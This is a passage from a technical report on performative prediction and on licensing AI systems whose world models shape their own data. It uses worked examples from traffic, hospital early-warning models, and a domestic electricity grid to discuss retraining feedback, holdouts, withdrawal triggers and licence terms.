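*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) also covers changes in outcomes. It starts from a best guess at the distribution map and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across all maps within a set distance of that guess. The same reasoning applies to a harm limit. On the first road, where the response slope is 0.5, the highest forecast within the limit on diverted traffic was 0.2. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the limit must hold at 0.75, which lowers the highest allowed forecast to 0.133.

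The method's main version measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite between two distributions that share no possible outcomes. If the guess for the first road puts all the probability on a single level of congestion for each forecast, every other slope is infinitely far from it. So the guess must already give some probability to the outcomes that the validator wants to guard against.

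### Limiting how far a whole policy can move

An AI system's policy usually has many adjustable parts, so a single threshold may not describe a change to it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a new policy with an existing one known to be safe enough. The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a large one leaves the new policy almost unrestricted.

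The subscription company's safe policy gives a discount to 5% of the people who say they will leave, and the new policy would give one to 60%. So far, 20% of discounts have gone to people who were bluffing, and the company wants such mistakes to occur in at most 5% of cases. The new policy would make them in 12%. With β = 2, the cap reduces the probability of a discount from 0.6 to 0.1, while the probability of no discount stays at 0.4. After rescaling, 20% of people get a discount, and the predicted rate of mistakes is 4%.

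The method finds a suitable β by reweighting the data from earlier policies, starting with the safe one. It doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as the policy gets more cautious. Any existing policy with an acceptable risk can be the starting point, so the method can be used for the epidemic system, which can't start by doing nothing. In one test, a language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem designed to resemble protein engineering. Over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints when there was no control. Moderate control made violations less frequent and also led to slightly better sequences.

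The constraints in that test were fixed, but subscribers can learn to bluff. If more generous discounts double the share of bluffers to 40%, the company's mistakes rise to 8% of cases. The company can't predict this from the data it collected under the safe policy. Prinster and colleagues' method accounts for changes in what the system does, but not in how people respond. They state that they assume a stationary environment, and that a change in the situations the system faces may require recalibration.

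A safety margin calibrated under one policy isn't valid for the next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, adds an offset to the margin based on how much the change of policy could shift the errors. This resembles the guard in Li and colleagues' procedure, but it applies to whole policies. For the subscription company, an offset of 4 percentage points would have been enough to rule out β = 2. As with τ, someone has to justify the bound that the method assumes on the shift.

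### Calibrating where retraining settles

A safety margin can itself change how people behave. If an autonomous car leaves a larger gap, other drivers may cut in more often, and the car then needs a different gap. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) therefore look for a margin that is still right after other drivers have responded to it, just as a performatively stable model fits the data that its own deployment produces.

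Mahrous and Di Pietro develop the statistical theory of this approach. An organisation retrains its model repeatedly until it is nearly stable, then uses fresh data from the deployed model to set the margin. If the model is a distance d from the stable one and the sensitivity is L, coverage at the stable point falls below the nominal level by at most Ld. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, a nominal 90% range contains the outcome at least 88% of the time.

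The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², because feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the probability of an event differs by 1 percentage point between two worlds, whatever forecast someone publishes. If L = 0.9, the stable forecasts in the two worlds differ by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 percentage points. Detecting the original 1-point difference takes much more data than detecting a 10-point one. In theory, a system with L = 0.5 needs about 4 times as much data as one that doesn't respond, a system with L = 0.7 needs 11 times as much, and a system with L = 0.9 needs 100 times as much. In simulations, a fitted curve gave about 200 cases for L = 0 and 1,290 for L = 0.7. The increase is less than elevenfold because the curve includes a fixed number of cases needed at any L.

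When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible response without sometimes giving a range that includes every outcome. For example, suppose the true probability of a bank failure is always 0.1 percentage points above the published forecast in one world, up to a maximum of 99.9%, and 0.1 points below it in another, down to a minimum of 0.1%. After a forecast of 50%, the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, and a validator would need about 250,000 observations to tell them apart by two standard errors. Yet repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 99.9% in the first world and 0.1% in the second. A smaller gap would take even more data to detect, so for any amount of data there is a pair of worlds too similar to distinguish.

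This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with L above 1 may still be manageable. The value of 1 is also only meaningful when the forecast and the outcome are on comparable scales, as they are for a published probability. Li and colleagues' γ of 1.38 doesn't make their procedure impossible, because γ measures how much the loss changes per unit of threshold, and their procedure limits the average loss instead of predicting a range of outcomes.

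For a validator, the main difference between the two approaches is when the protection applies. If its assumptions hold, Li and colleagues' procedure keeps the loss within the limit at every step. Mahrous and Di Pietro guarantee coverage only near the stable point, so people have no such protection during the retraining that leads there. Their guarantee also holds only on average over the whole population, so it may not hold for a particular group.

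If L is too high, collecting more data won't help, so Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. Suppose that each percentage point added to a published forecast moves the outcome by 1.2 points when everyone sees it, and by proportionally less when fewer people do. Showing the forecast to half of the people reduces L from 1.2 to 0.6, and the system then needs about 6 times as much data as one that doesn't respond. Showing it to a quarter reduces L to 0.3, and the system needs about twice as much. The guarantee then depends on keeping the audience that small for as long as the licence lasts.

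## Monitoring and retraining a model that shapes its own data

A bound on the response can stop holding after a validator has granted a licence, so someone has to keep checking the world model while the AI system is acting. Usually, they compare predictions with outcomes and retrain the model on recent data when the errors grow. But if people act on the predictions, the outcomes partly reflect the model's influence, and both the comparison and the retraining can mislead.

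### Good predictions that count as errors

Hospitals provide some of the best-studied examples, because staff act on a model's warnings and record what happens next. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and a standard evaluation counts the warning as a false alarm.

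Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the model, and that it warns about 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Treatment prevents half of the predicted events |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 patients with a warning | 80 | 40 |
| Events among the 800 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Share of warnings followed by an event | 40% | 20% |
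| Share of events preceded by a warning | 80% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns. If the treatment always worked, the last two rows would both be 0%, and the model would look worthless even though it would be at its most useful to the hospital.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) took a published hospital model and simulated effective treatment for the patients it had flagged. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model hadn't changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 biased the share of events preceded by a warning by about 40%, and the share of warnings followed by an event by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

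However, a bad model can produce the same record. Suppose only 60 patients would have deteriorated without the model, 40 of them had a warning, and the treatment does nothing. Every number in the right-hand column stays the same. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works.

Ansari and colleagues use an estimate of the treatment's effect to add back the events that the warnings prevented. If the treatment lowers these patients' risk by 20 percentage points, and 200 more patients get it because of the warnings, it prevents 40 events. Adding these to the 40 observed events gives a corrected share of warnings followed by an event of (40 + 40)/200, or 40%. If the treatment has no effect, the share remains 20%. The correction worked well in their simulations, but estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both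 who gets treated and who deteriorates, and nobody can verify that the records include all of it.

Adding treatment as a model input can make the problem worse. Staff treat sicker patients more often, so a model fitted to ordinary records may associate treatment with higher risk.

The deterioration rate among patients without a warning needs no correction if the model influences care only through its warnings. In the example, this rate is 2.5% in both columns, so a rise would be a sign of a real problem. This no longer holds if staff give less attention to patients without a warning.

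A prediction that causes the event it predicts makes the model appear more accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Each death seems to confirm the prediction, and the hospital would never find out whether better ECMO technology could now save some of these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed for radiotherapy that a harmful model can keep its accuracy after deployment.

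A guardrail that blocks an AI system's actions has a similar problem, because a blocked action leaves no outcome to check.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when hospitals retrain models on such outcomes. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions from one hospital system in New York and one in Boston.

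In the first simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, trained a model to predict deaths using one period, and simulated its use in the next. They changed the recorded outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients who had died after a correct warning, as if the warning had saved them. They also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of the model. They then retrained the model on the altered records, set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

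| Measure | Model has no effect | 5% of correct warnings save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| AUC after one retraining | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Specificity after one retraining | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Average specificity over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Specificity is the share of survivors who don't get a warning. After one retraining, the share who got an unnecessary warning rose from 56% to 73%. When half of the correct warnings saved the patient, average specificity fell further, to 0.41. Most of the damage came in the first two or three rounds.

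The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), reports that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of that range. The average loss of 20% is probably a better guide, because performance fluctuated widely between periods. Some of the loss may not be real, because the researchers evaluated the retrained models on records that still contained the altered outcomes. But those models also tended to underestimate risk, which is dangerous for a patient who no longer gets a warning.

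One model can also contaminate another's training data. In the second simulation, a hospital used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the first model's correct warnings were effective, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a validator who looked only at the AUC could easily have missed the problem.

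The third simulation ran both models together. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and could make the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, they invalidated 118 of the 23,053 kidney predictions, rising to 5,841 when they acted on 75%. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

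They also tried two remedies for retraining, neither of which fully restored performance. One gave the new model a record of which patients had been treated because of an earlier prediction, but the model relied on it too heavily. The other removed those patients from the data, which left fewer examples of the outcome to learn from.

These results depend on assumptions about how often staff follow warnings and how well the treatments work. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. The results show how retraining can fail in realistic data, but they don't measure how often it fails in hospitals.

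### When repeated retraining settles down

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains the mechanism with the example of a drug that makes emergency hospital admission more likely. Doctors learn of the danger from a risk score and take patients off the drug, so admissions fall. Analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. The new score underestimates the drug's danger, so doctors who rely on it may leave patients on the drug.

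Repeatedly updating a model can make its predictions swing back and forth. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain symptoms deteriorate without treatment and 20% with it, and that staff treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so staff treat these patients and 20% deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 20%, so staff don't treat them and 40% deteriorate. With yearly retraining, these patients would go untreated every other year.

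Liley and colleagues prove that this can also happen without a sharp cut-off. They assume that a higher predicted risk leads to more intervention and therefore to lower actual risk, so exactly one prediction comes true. If each extra point of predicted risk near that prediction lowers the actual risk by more than one point, updating never settles on it. Unless the first prediction is already correct, the predictions end up alternating between two values, even if every new model fits its own data perfectly.

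In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update medical models if they monitored performance. Liley and colleagues call the proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because of the problems with updating.

#### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2020, covering responses in either direction and models with many parameters. In each round, retraining picks the model that best fits the data produced by the previous one:

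θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

The theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε.
- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* in the model's parameters, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The loss is *β-smooth* in the data, which means that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. The slope here is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters.

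If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model θₛ, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at most εβ/γ each round:

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

Here γ describes the loss, whereas Li and colleagues use the same letter for a bound on sensitivity.

The proof, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data θ produces, and let φ be a second model.

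1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data from the two models differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. By smoothness, the average slope of the loss at any given model differs between the two sets of data by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so the average slope there is zero. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. By strong convexity, that slope is at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and the best fit to θ's data, G(θ).

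Combining the last two steps gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − φ‖.

If the factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model that retraining leaves unchanged. Setting φ to that model gives the rate of convergence.

For the road forecasts, squared error has γ = 2 and β = 2, so retraining converges if the sensitivity is below 1. Each retraining sets the next forecast to the congestion just observed, because that value best fits the round's data. The table compares the first road with a more responsive one, where congestion is 0.8 − 1.2p, or zero if that is negative.

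| Round | Forecast, first road | Congestion, first road | Forecast, responsive road | Congestion, responsive road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.8 | 0 |

On the first road, the forecast's distance from 0.533 halves each round, as the theorem predicts. On the responsive road, the forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0 indefinitely, and the error stays the same size. A forecast of about 0.364 would come true there, but retraining doesn't lead to it. Even if the service started at 0.37, its forecasts would swing further from 0.364 each round and reach the same cycle after 23 retrainings.

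Smaller updates can stop this kind of oscillation. If the service publishes the average of its previous forecast and the congestion it just observed, the forecasts on the responsive road go from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.364. Averaging doesn't help when a rise in the forecast causes a larger rise in the outcome (a slope above 1), as in a bank run, because the forecasts still move away from the balance point, only more slowly.

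Perdomo and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails if any of the three conditions is removed. Neural networks usually violate strong convexity, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Retraining may still converge, but a validator would have to confirm this by observation.

#### Slow responses and responses with a memory

The theorem applies to the basic distribution map, in which people respond fully before each retraining and earlier models have no lasting effect. Brown and colleagues introduced the extension with memory, which Rodemann and colleagues also use.

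A slow response can make retraining more stable. If drivers on the responsive road complete only 30% of their remaining adjustment between retrainings, the forecasts go from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.39, and approach 0.364. If the service instead waits for drivers to adjust fully before each retraining, the forecasts cycle endlessly, as in the table. Waiting gives a better measurement of the response, but here the service would also have to make smaller updates to avoid the cycle.

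When the response depends on history, the final state can also depend on it. Two cities with the same final model may end up with different traffic because one previously used a worse model and its drivers found other routes. So a model's stability in one city is weak evidence about the other.

### Settling on a false belief

Convergence shows only that the latest data fit the model, which can happen even if the model is wrong about cause and effect. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent who chooses the best action according to their causal beliefs, observes the result and updates those beliefs. The agent reaches a *steady state* when the beliefs can explain the results of the chosen action, and then has no reason to change the beliefs or the action.

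One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The tribe has never missed a day, so every sunrise seems to confirm the belief. The other is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. The scheme worked for a while, but people began breeding cobras for the money, many escaped, and the number of snakes in the city rose. The governor's original belief couldn't explain the increase, so he learned that the bounty had been a mistake.

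The difference arises because the odds between two causal models change by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to what the agent observes after acting. The sun will rise after the ritual whether or not the ritual matters, so the ratio is 1 and the odds never change. Skipping the ritual once would settle the question, but the tribe thinks this would be a disaster. By contrast, a model in which bounties only reduce the number of cobras assigns almost no probability to a rise in their number.

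The hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with a transplant, believing they would die even with it, is in the same position as the tribe because it observes only patients who don't get it. A guardrail can end up in the same position by blocking a whole class of harmless actions. More of the same data won't correct the error. The organisation would have to act against the model's advice in a few cases, which is reasonable for a reversible action with limited harm but not for a potentially catastrophic one.

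The governor's case is only partly reassuring. The early results supported the bounty, so an evaluator would have approved it at that stage. A surprise also shows that some belief is wrong, but not which one. If the governor had blamed a wet season, he might have raised the bounty. Halpern and colleagues find that revising beliefs after surprises may not lead to correct beliefs or stable behaviour, even after infinitely many observations.

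### What to log and whom to hold out

A validator can't reconstruct the model's influence later unless the organisation records it at the time. For each prediction or proposed action, the log should contain:

- the model version, the inputs and the prediction
- who saw the prediction, and when
- what they did, and whether the prediction changed their decision
- other models' predictions about the same person or market
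- the person's condition after the intervention as well as before it
- the eventual outcome

Vaid and colleagues warn that, without such a log, a hospital may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction from future training data. Records of whether staff followed the advice also help explain a fall in measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success when staff usually follow the model's advice.

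Logging can start before anyone sees the predictions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a "silent trial", in which the model makes live predictions that nobody receives. This gives a baseline for accuracy, but no information about how people respond to the predictions.

After deployment, a *holdout* provides the comparison that the log can't. Liley and colleagues suggest randomly choosing some people in each round and not calculating scores for them. These people's outcomes show what happens without the model, and analysts can use them to fit the next model without the effects of the current one. People in the holdout lose any benefit the model provides.

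In the earlier example, the warnings prevented 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. For a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, the number of extra deteriorations and the precision under different holdouts would be as follows.

| Share held out | Patients held out | Extra deteriorations per year | Standard error of the measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 1.4 points |
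| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 0.7 points |

The true effect is 4 percentage points, so the smallest holdout could easily miss it. The 5% holdout would usually detect it, but would cause 20 additional deteriorations a year. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many patients and causes four times as much harm.

The ethical case for a holdout is strongest at the start, when nobody knows whether the model helps and held-out patients may be better off without it, and weakens as evidence of a benefit accumulates. Ansari and colleagues note that once a model is part of standard care, withholding its predictions may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get. A hospital could therefore start with a large holdout, shrink it once the effect is clear, and enlarge it again after a major change. It could also calculate predictions for held-out patients only after their outcomes are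 known, so that nobody holds back a warning they already have.

Holding out individuals may not be enough if staff who see warnings about some patients start to treat others differently. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss randomising whole hospitals, units or teams, which can take years and be very expensive. In traffic or lending, acting on some people also affects those held out (interference), so the holdout has to be a separate city or market.

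### Separating the model's effect from outside drift

A deployed model must also handle changes it didn't cause. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. They found substantial drift, which the model's predictions couldn't have caused because the test used existing records.

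Liley and colleagues describe naive updating as treating errors caused by the model's own interventions as if they came from outside drift. A holdout can separate the two causes. Suppose 10% of patients deteriorated in every ward before deployment. A year later, the rate is 12% in the holdout wards, which don't use the model, and 7% in the wards that do. Outside changes therefore raised the rate by 2 points, and the model lowered it by 5. A before-and-after comparison in the wards using the model would have shown a benefit of only 3 points.

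Comparing errors and outcomes in both groups suggests what to do next.

| Errors in the holdout | Errors where the model is used | Outcomes compared with the holdout | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than before | Larger by a similar amount | The same | Outside drift | Refit the model on holdout data |
| Unchanged | Larger | Better | Warnings prevent the events | Keep the model, and don't retrain it on the altered outcomes |
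| Unchanged | Smaller | Worse | Predictions cause the events | Suspend the model |
| Unchanged | Larger | Worse | People have adapted in a harmful way | Suspend the model and revise the response model |

Several of these things can happen at once, so the table is a starting point for an investigation. A small holdout may contain too few cases to refit a complicated model. In that case, an organisation could use the holdout to correct the model's average predictions and wait for more data before changing anything else.

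Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. A world model already does this, and it can be retrained on data collected after deployment without confusing treated and untreated cases. But it needs data in which similar people received different treatments, ideally at random, and it still needs a response model.

Errors from earlier stages of a world model's operation can also persist through updates, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The survey divides the model's operation into six stages, ending with feedback and updates, and lists both deliberate attacks and accidental failures at that last stage. It also notes that a policy trained on a world model's simulated experience can keep the model's biases after it stops using the model. Correcting the world model therefore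 doesn't correct policies that have already learned from it.

### When to withdraw, and what withdrawal leaves behind

The validator should decide before deployment what will trigger a withdrawal, because an organisation that profits from a system will find reasons to keep it. Lower accuracy shouldn't be a trigger by itself, since it may mean that the warnings work. Better triggers include:

- harm above the limit in the safety specification, or above the holdout's rate by a set margin
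- a measured response larger than the bound on which the licence relies
- retraining that doesn't settle down
- a failure of the log or the holdout, or the arrival of another automated system that acts on the same people

A simple check on retraining is to divide the size of each update by the size of the one before. On the first road, the forecast changes by 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5. On the responsive road, every change is 0.8, so the ratio is 1. If the ratio stays near or above 1 while the changes are still much larger than the sampling error, the organisation should stop retraining and find out why.

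Frequent checks produce false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent. Lowering the monthly rate to about 0.4% reduces the yearly chance to 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. When the possible harm is serious, it is better to keep the sensitive test and respond to an alarm with a temporary pause. Detection is also slow when outcomes arrive late. If borrowers take up to two years to default, a trigger based on defaults may leave the bank with two years of bad loans.

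Withdrawing a system stops its actions but may not undo their effects. Suppose the service on the first road has been publishing a forecast of 0.533, which diverts traffic equal to 0.267 of the road's capacity. When it stops, half of that traffic keeps using the residential streets because the drivers now know them. Congestion on the main road rises to 0.667 instead of returning to 0.8, so the old historical model is now wrong even though nobody is publishing forecasts. In a popular version of the cobra story, breeders released their snakes when the government cancelled the bounty, so the withdrawal made things worse.

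Vaid and colleagues point out that outcomes altered by a model remain permanently in patients' records. A hospital that withdraws one model and later trains another therefore has to know which records the first one influenced.

The validator should therefore predict and test the consequences of withdrawal, as for any other action. The service could stop publishing forecasts in one city first and compare it with a holdout city that never had them. If congestion is 0.667 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the difference of 0.133 is the effect that remains after the forecasts stop. A hospital also needs staff who can manage without the warnings. Nurses who have relied on them for years may be slower to notice that a patient is deteriorating than nurses in the holdout wards, who will have stayed in practice.

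## Judging a request to license actions on such a model

An organisation that wants a licence will usually give the reviewer a world model, a record of its tests and a description of what the AI system would do. The reviewer has to judge whether the tests are good evidence of how well the model will work for that use. Engineers have long had the same problem with simulations of spacecraft and medical implants, so their standards are a reasonable place to start.

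### How engineers compare tests with use

A piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. Crater's predictions were conservative within its validated limits, but this piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in its tests. When Crater predicted deep damage, the engineers discounted the result, because they knew that the model exaggerated the damage from small debris. Columbia broke up on re-entry. (The fatal hole was in the edge of the wing, a part that Crater didn't model.)

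The Columbia accident led to a NASA standard for models and simulations. NASA says one of the standard's original aims was to show decision makers when a model was being used outside its limits of operation. The current edition (NASA, 2024) also requires guidance on use and a risk assessment, and it separates the assessment of a model's capability from that of its results. Crater was capable within its limits, but that didn't justify trusting the engineers' conclusions about the foam.

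ASME V&V 40, a standard for computational models of medical devices, starts from the *context of use*, a statement of the model's role in a particular decision. The more influence the model has on the decision, and the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence the model needs. The assessor also judges how relevant each test is to the context of use. If a world model's output alone determines whether an AI system may act, the model has the greatest possible influence, so it would need strong evidence even if the possible harm were moderate.

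*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computational modeling and simulation* (Pilch, Oberkampf and Trucano) describes a scheme from Sandia National Laboratories for assessing simulations that solve physics equations. It has four levels of maturity for each part of the work, such as validation and uncertainty estimation. A high level doesn't establish that the model is accurate enough for a given application. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that Sandia has used the scheme mainly for simulations of nuclear weapons.

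All three approaches depend on comparing the conditions of the tests with the conditions of use. *Defining predictive maturity for validated numerical simulations* found, for a model of how beryllium deforms, that covering the range of conditions mattered as much as fitting the data closely. For a metal, those conditions are things like temperature and pressure. For people, at least three more belong on the list:

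- the policy, since people respond differently to a standing rule than to a single surprise
- its scale, since a small pilot can be harmless when full deployment isn't
- public knowledge of it, since people can respond to a policy they have only heard about

"Context of use" and "limits of operation" are broad enough to include these conditions, but a modeller used to listing temperatures may not think to list how many people have read about the policy. The reviewer should therefore ask for all three conditions by name rather than assume that a good score under one of these standards covers them.

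The standards fit world models awkwardly in two other ways. An earlier edition of the NASA standard, quoted in NASA's software engineering handbook, did not apply to models embedded in control software, and a world model that approves actions automatically is arguably one of those. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the company Validas' guide to the current edition, the highest validation level requires all the model's outputs to agree with real data across the full range of operation. When people respond to the system, that range includes full deployment, so nobody could reach this level before getting the licence.

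### Cheap electricity for 100,000 homes

Suppose a local electricity network can carry 100 MW and serves 100,000 homes. An AI system is to notify homes before any hour when electricity will be cheap. Based on records from before any notices were sent, the predicted peak in such an hour is 94 MW, with a standard deviation of 2 MW. Each notified home moves 0.5 kW of its use into the cheap hour, for example by running the washing machine then.

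The organisation's world model, fitted to those records, predicts 94 MW however many notices the system sends. Adding two standard deviations gives 98 MW, so according to the model, sending notices to every home is acceptable. The organisation has also run a pilot with 1,000 homes over 30 cheap hours, and reports that the results agreed with the model.

The pilot's measured average load of 94.5 MW is consistent with the predicted 94 MW, because the pilot added only 0.5 MW and an average over 30 hours has a standard error of 0.37 MW. With 100,000 homes, the same error per home makes the prediction 50 MW too low, and the load reaches 144 MW.

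| Condition of use | Past data | Pilot | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No notices | Notices for 30 cheap hours | Notices before every cheap hour, indefinitely |
| Homes notified | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Who knows about the notices | Nobody | The participants | Everyone |
| Load added by the notices | 0 | 0.5 MW | 50 MW |

The pilot could have been useful if the organisation had looked at individual homes. If the organisation used only the network's total load, it would need about 128 cheap hours with notices and 128 without for the effect to equal two standard errors. If use in a given hour varies between homes with a standard deviation of 1 kW, comparing the meters of 1,000 notified homes with those of 1,000 others would measure the response to within about 0.09 kW in a single hour.

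Once the reviewer knows the response, they can calculate how many homes the notices can cover. Keeping two standard deviations in reserve leaves 100 − 94 − 4 = 2 MW for the notices, which is enough for 4,000 homes at 0.5 kW each.

Whether two standard deviations are enough depends on the safety specification. With 4,000 homes notified, the chance of an overload is about 2.3% in each cheap hour, compared with 0.13% without notices. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one overload in 30 of them is about 50%. This may be acceptable if an overload only wears out a transformer a little faster. If the specification allows at most a 5% chance of any overload over the 30 hours, the reserve must be about 2.9 standard deviations, and the licence covers fewer than 300 homes.

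#### What could make 4,000 too many

The 0.5 kW figure comes from a pilot whose participants had little time to change their habits. If cheap hours become regular, some households may buy an electric car charger that switches on when a notice arrives. If each charger draws 7 kW, 2 MW is enough for only 285 such homes. The reviewer could exclude homes with chargers, or require a device that limits how much load each notified home can add.

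People may also pass the notices on. If 5% of the 96,000 homes without a notice hear about the cheap hour and respond the same way, they add another 2.4 MW, and the chance of an overload rises to about 21%. Other AI systems can use up the reserve too. If a second company is licensed to notify 4,000 homes on the same network, each licence is sound by itself, but together they raise the chance of an overload to about 16%. The reviewer therefore has to count all licences on the network against the same 2 MW.

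When the AI system uses the world model to choose among plans, Wang and colleagues point out, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the system compares 100 schedules of notices that would all produce the same peak, and that the model's errors vary independently between schedules with a standard deviation of 1 MW. The lowest predicted peak will be about 2.5 MW too low on average, which is more than the entire budget. A reviewer who tested the model on randomly chosen schedules would miss this bias, because the average error would be zero, so the model has to pass when tested on the schedules that the system would choose.

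#### Terms of the licence

A licence for this system could have the following terms.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Notices in the pilot's wording, to at most 4,000 homes per cheap hour on this network, none of which has a car charger |
| Shared limit | At most 2 MW of added load from all automated systems together |
| Public knowledge | Notices go only to the chosen homes; the licence is suspended if a newspaper or an app starts to publish them |
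| Monitoring | Meter readings from notified homes and from comparison homes after every notice |
| Automatic reduction | Fewer notices if the response exceeds 0.5 kW per home or the forecast without notices exceeds 94 MW |
| Power to stop | The network operator can block a notice without the organisation's consent |
| Expiry | The end of the season, or any change to the AI system, the world model or the wording |

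The licence expires because the conditions it was based on change even if the system works perfectly. If the load without notices grows by 1 MW, the budget halves and the limit falls to 2,000 homes. Zou (2026) makes a similar point about autonomous vehicles in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A vehicle validated under certain assumptions about visibility and its sensors has to keep checking whether they still hold and, if they don't, assess how that affects safety.

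Someone must be able to stop the system before it sends a notice, because nobody can recall a notice that 4,000 homes have read. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that it should be clear for every deployment who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if that evidence proves inadequate. The paper is about models of physical environments, but it ties validation to the intended use instead of the type of model. That suits the grid case well, because the same world model could be adequate for sending 4,000 notices and useless for sending 100,000.

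The reviewer should refuse the original request because the evidence shows that it would overload the network. Notifying 100,000 homes stays within the budget only if each adds less than 20 W, and the measured response is 25 times that. Even if nobody had measured the response, the reviewer should refuse, because the pilot's total load could not have revealed an effect as small as 20 W per home. A test that found no response is weak evidence unless it could have detected the smallest response that matters at the requested scale. Other grounds for refusal are that nobody outside the organisation can stop the system, or that the harm would be irreversible and the applicant has no bound on the response.

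The organisation can still send notices to more than 4,000 homes. A load forecast with a standard deviation of 1 MW instead of 2 would double the budget, so 8,000 homes could get notices. The system could also notify 4,000 homes at a time in rotation, so that each home got a notice before every 25th cheap hour. But rotation is a new policy, and people who rarely get a notice may save up their laundry for it. The reviewer would therefore need to see the response measured again, preferably in a release that grows in steps.

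### Whether a licence can cover society-wide action

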